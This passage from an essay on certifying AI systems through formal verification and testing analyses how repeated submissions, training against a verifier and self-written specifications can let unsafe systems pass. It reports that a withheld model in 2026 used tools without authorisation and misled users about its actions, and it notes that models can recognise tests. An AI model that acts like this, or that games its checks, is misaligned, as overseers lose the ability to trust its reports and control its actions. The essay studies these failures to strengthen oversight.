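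If the verifier refuses a system because it has found a counterexample, a situation in which the policy breaks the specification, anyone can confirm the refusal by replaying that situation in a simulation, without releasing the system. This check isn't possible when the verifier has merely failed to find a proof. Ammann wants the programme's software to store counterexamples and use them in the next search for a system that passes. That makes refusals more informative, and it also gives the developer a precise guide to what the verifier will reject next time.

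### Revising until a version passes

Verification is supposed to make systems safer by leading developers to revise failed systems and submit them again, but repeated submissions also give unsafe versions more chances to pass, as with the developer who made 50 attempts.

Suppose a verifier certifies any system that completes 29 test runs without a failure. A system that fails one time in ten, which is right at the tolerance, gets through with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. If the developer submits 20 independent variants that are all this unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is

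1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The company then releases the variant that passed. Its certificate looks the same as one that a safe system earned on the first attempt.

A certificate is weaker evidence of safety when it took more attempts to get. Suppose half of all developers can build only systems that fail one time in ten, and the other half build systems that fail one time in fifty. The safer systems pass the 29 runs about 56% of the time. If a system passes on the first attempt, the chance that it is unsafe is 8%. The chance rises to 28% if it first passes on the third attempt, and to 99% if it first passes on the tenth. A verifier that keeps no record of earlier submissions can't tell these cases apart.

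A verifier could make the test stricter to account for repeated attempts. Using 57 runs instead of 29 brings the chance that any of 20 unsafe variants passes back down to about 5%, so doubling the testing offsets a twentyfold increase in submissions. But a system that fails one time in fifty then passes 32% of the time instead of 56%, and the stricter test therefore produces more refusals that nobody will ever check.

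The figure of 64% assumes that the variants are independent, and revised versions of one system usually aren't. If they all behave alike in the tests, twenty are little more likely than one to produce a pass. But a developer who studies each failure and adjusts the system to the test may need far fewer than twenty attempts. Gumbau Mezquita claims to prove that for any verifier with limited resources that doesn't arbitrarily reject correct evidence, there is a sequence of versions that passes at every stage while violating the specification throughout. Developers who keep only the versions that pass are effectively searching for such a sequence, but his preprint establishes at most that one exists, which gives little indication of how often they would come across it.

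Training can automate the search for false passes. Delgrange suggests using the verifier's output to reward a language model for each successful verification and penalize it for each counterexample. Training may then involve thousands or millions of submissions, so even a one-in-a-million false-pass rate would be too high.

A sound proof avoids this feedback. If the verifier never certifies a policy that violates the specification, no unsafe variant can pass, however many the developer submits. David Dalrymple, who then directed ARIA's programme, made a similar point in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). An AI system can learn to write incorrect code that passes tests, but feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit because a proof has to cover every case.

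This protection extends only to the world model and specification that the proof uses. Among many policies that provably satisfy an imperfect specification, training will tend to find those that exploit the imperfection. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The danger is greatest when the system that gains from passing also writes the assumptions. In part of Delgrange's scheme, a language model writes the program that serves as the world model and may also revise the specification. Such a model could make a warehouse easier to verify by leaving the forklifts out of the program. Delgrange acknowledges that errors in the abstraction or the specification can grow as the cycle repeats. It would be safer to let the AI search for policies and proofs, and leave the specification and the world model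 to people who gain nothing from a pass. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to concentrate their checking on these two parts.

### A cancelled release

OpenAI went through part of this loop in September 2026. It cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests raised safety concerns, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. *The New York Times* also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). On 6 October, Blaze Media still described the release as cancelled.

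OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. The Hungarian news site Origo reports in *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) that in tests the model sometimes went too far by trying to use a tool or service without permission, and that it was more inclined to mislead users about what it had done. Blaze Media quotes Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

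This refusal is better founded than one based on a missing proof, because the tests had found actual misbehaviour. Still, nobody will see how often the model would have misled real customers. OpenAI was the developer, the verifier and the operator, so its decision to hold back the product is more credible than a decision to release it would have been.

The refusal applied to one version. Origo reports that OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training, which could produce later models. The refused system would then keep running inside the company, and the developers of its successors would already know the verifier's objections. If the next version passes the same tests, the result will be weaker evidence than a first-time pass, especially since models can often recognise a test. OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by using new scenarios and reporting how many versions it had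 tried.

A pass for one version also doesn't carry over to the next. According to OpenAI's documentation, the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, respected more safety restrictions overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Origo reports that some safety measurements became worse again with GPT-6.1. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra acted outside its assigned task in some simulated cybersecurity tests.

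### Verifying what AI systems produce

ARIA has moved away from deciding which AI systems may run. In its original 2024 thesis, it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeeper" frameworks with mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has cancelled its plan to train specialised AI models, moved that plan's £18 million to software tools for verification, and chosen cybersecurity as its first application. AI agents will write programs along with proofs that they are correct, and a small trusted checker will examine the proofs.

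The feedbacks are easier to control for a product like Dalrymple's leading example in 2025, a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. Its specification can describe which messages the firewall lets through, and the proof can cover every possible message, including those from an attacker who has read the certificate. If the verifier refuses a firewall, engineers can still test it on a bench, where no real system depends on it. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

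People can still react to the certificate. A water company that trusts its verified firewall may connect more of its pumps to the internet, including some with faults the firewall doesn't address. A proof about the firewall also doesn't cover the AI agents that wrote it, so the decision whether to release them still depends on tests like OpenAI's.

When the programme extends to physical systems such as power grids, Ammann envisions certifying the main controller together with a monitor and a backup controller. This approach follows the 2024 paper and mainly addresses failures after a system passes. Untested refusals and repeated submissions need other measures, including some of the responses described earlier.

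### Responses to each feedback

An operator can partly test a refusal, for example, by running the refused system in a silent trial, as hospitals do, with its outputs hidden from the people who would act on them. For a system that gives medical advice, this shows how often the advice would have been wrong. It shows much less about an agent that trades or writes software, because the harm would come from the effects of its actions, which don't occur in a silent trial.

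A verifier that keeps its scenarios secret and reports only "certified" or "not certified" also slows down a developer who revises a system to suit it, because the developer learns little from each attempt. The developer can still succeed by luck, so the verifier also has to count the attempts.

| Feedback | Hiding | Committing | Conditional forecasting | Randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pass leads to weaker safeguards or wider access** | Fails, because the operator needs the verdict to decide. | Works if the operator fixes the safeguards and the access in advance and would lose more than he gains by changing them. | Works for the conditions that the certificate names. | Random inspections can deter the operator from dropping safeguards. |
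| **Nobody tests a refusal** | A silent trial tests the outputs but not their consequences. | Supplies no data. | Gives a forecast of what a release would have led to, which nobody can check. | Releasing a few refused systems at random supplies data, but only where a failure is tolerable. |
| **The developer revises a policy until it passes** | Secret scenarios slow the search but don't prevent lucky passes. | Works if the developer accepts a limit on attempts or the verifier tightens the test with each one. | Doesn't help, because the forecast for a pass is itself wrong. | New random scenarios prevent tuning to a fixed test but not lucky passes. |
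| **A refused system runs internally** | Fails, because the developer chooses to run it. | Works if the developer shuts the system down or contains it. | Works if internal use has its own certificate. | Random inspections can enforce the shutdown or the containment. |
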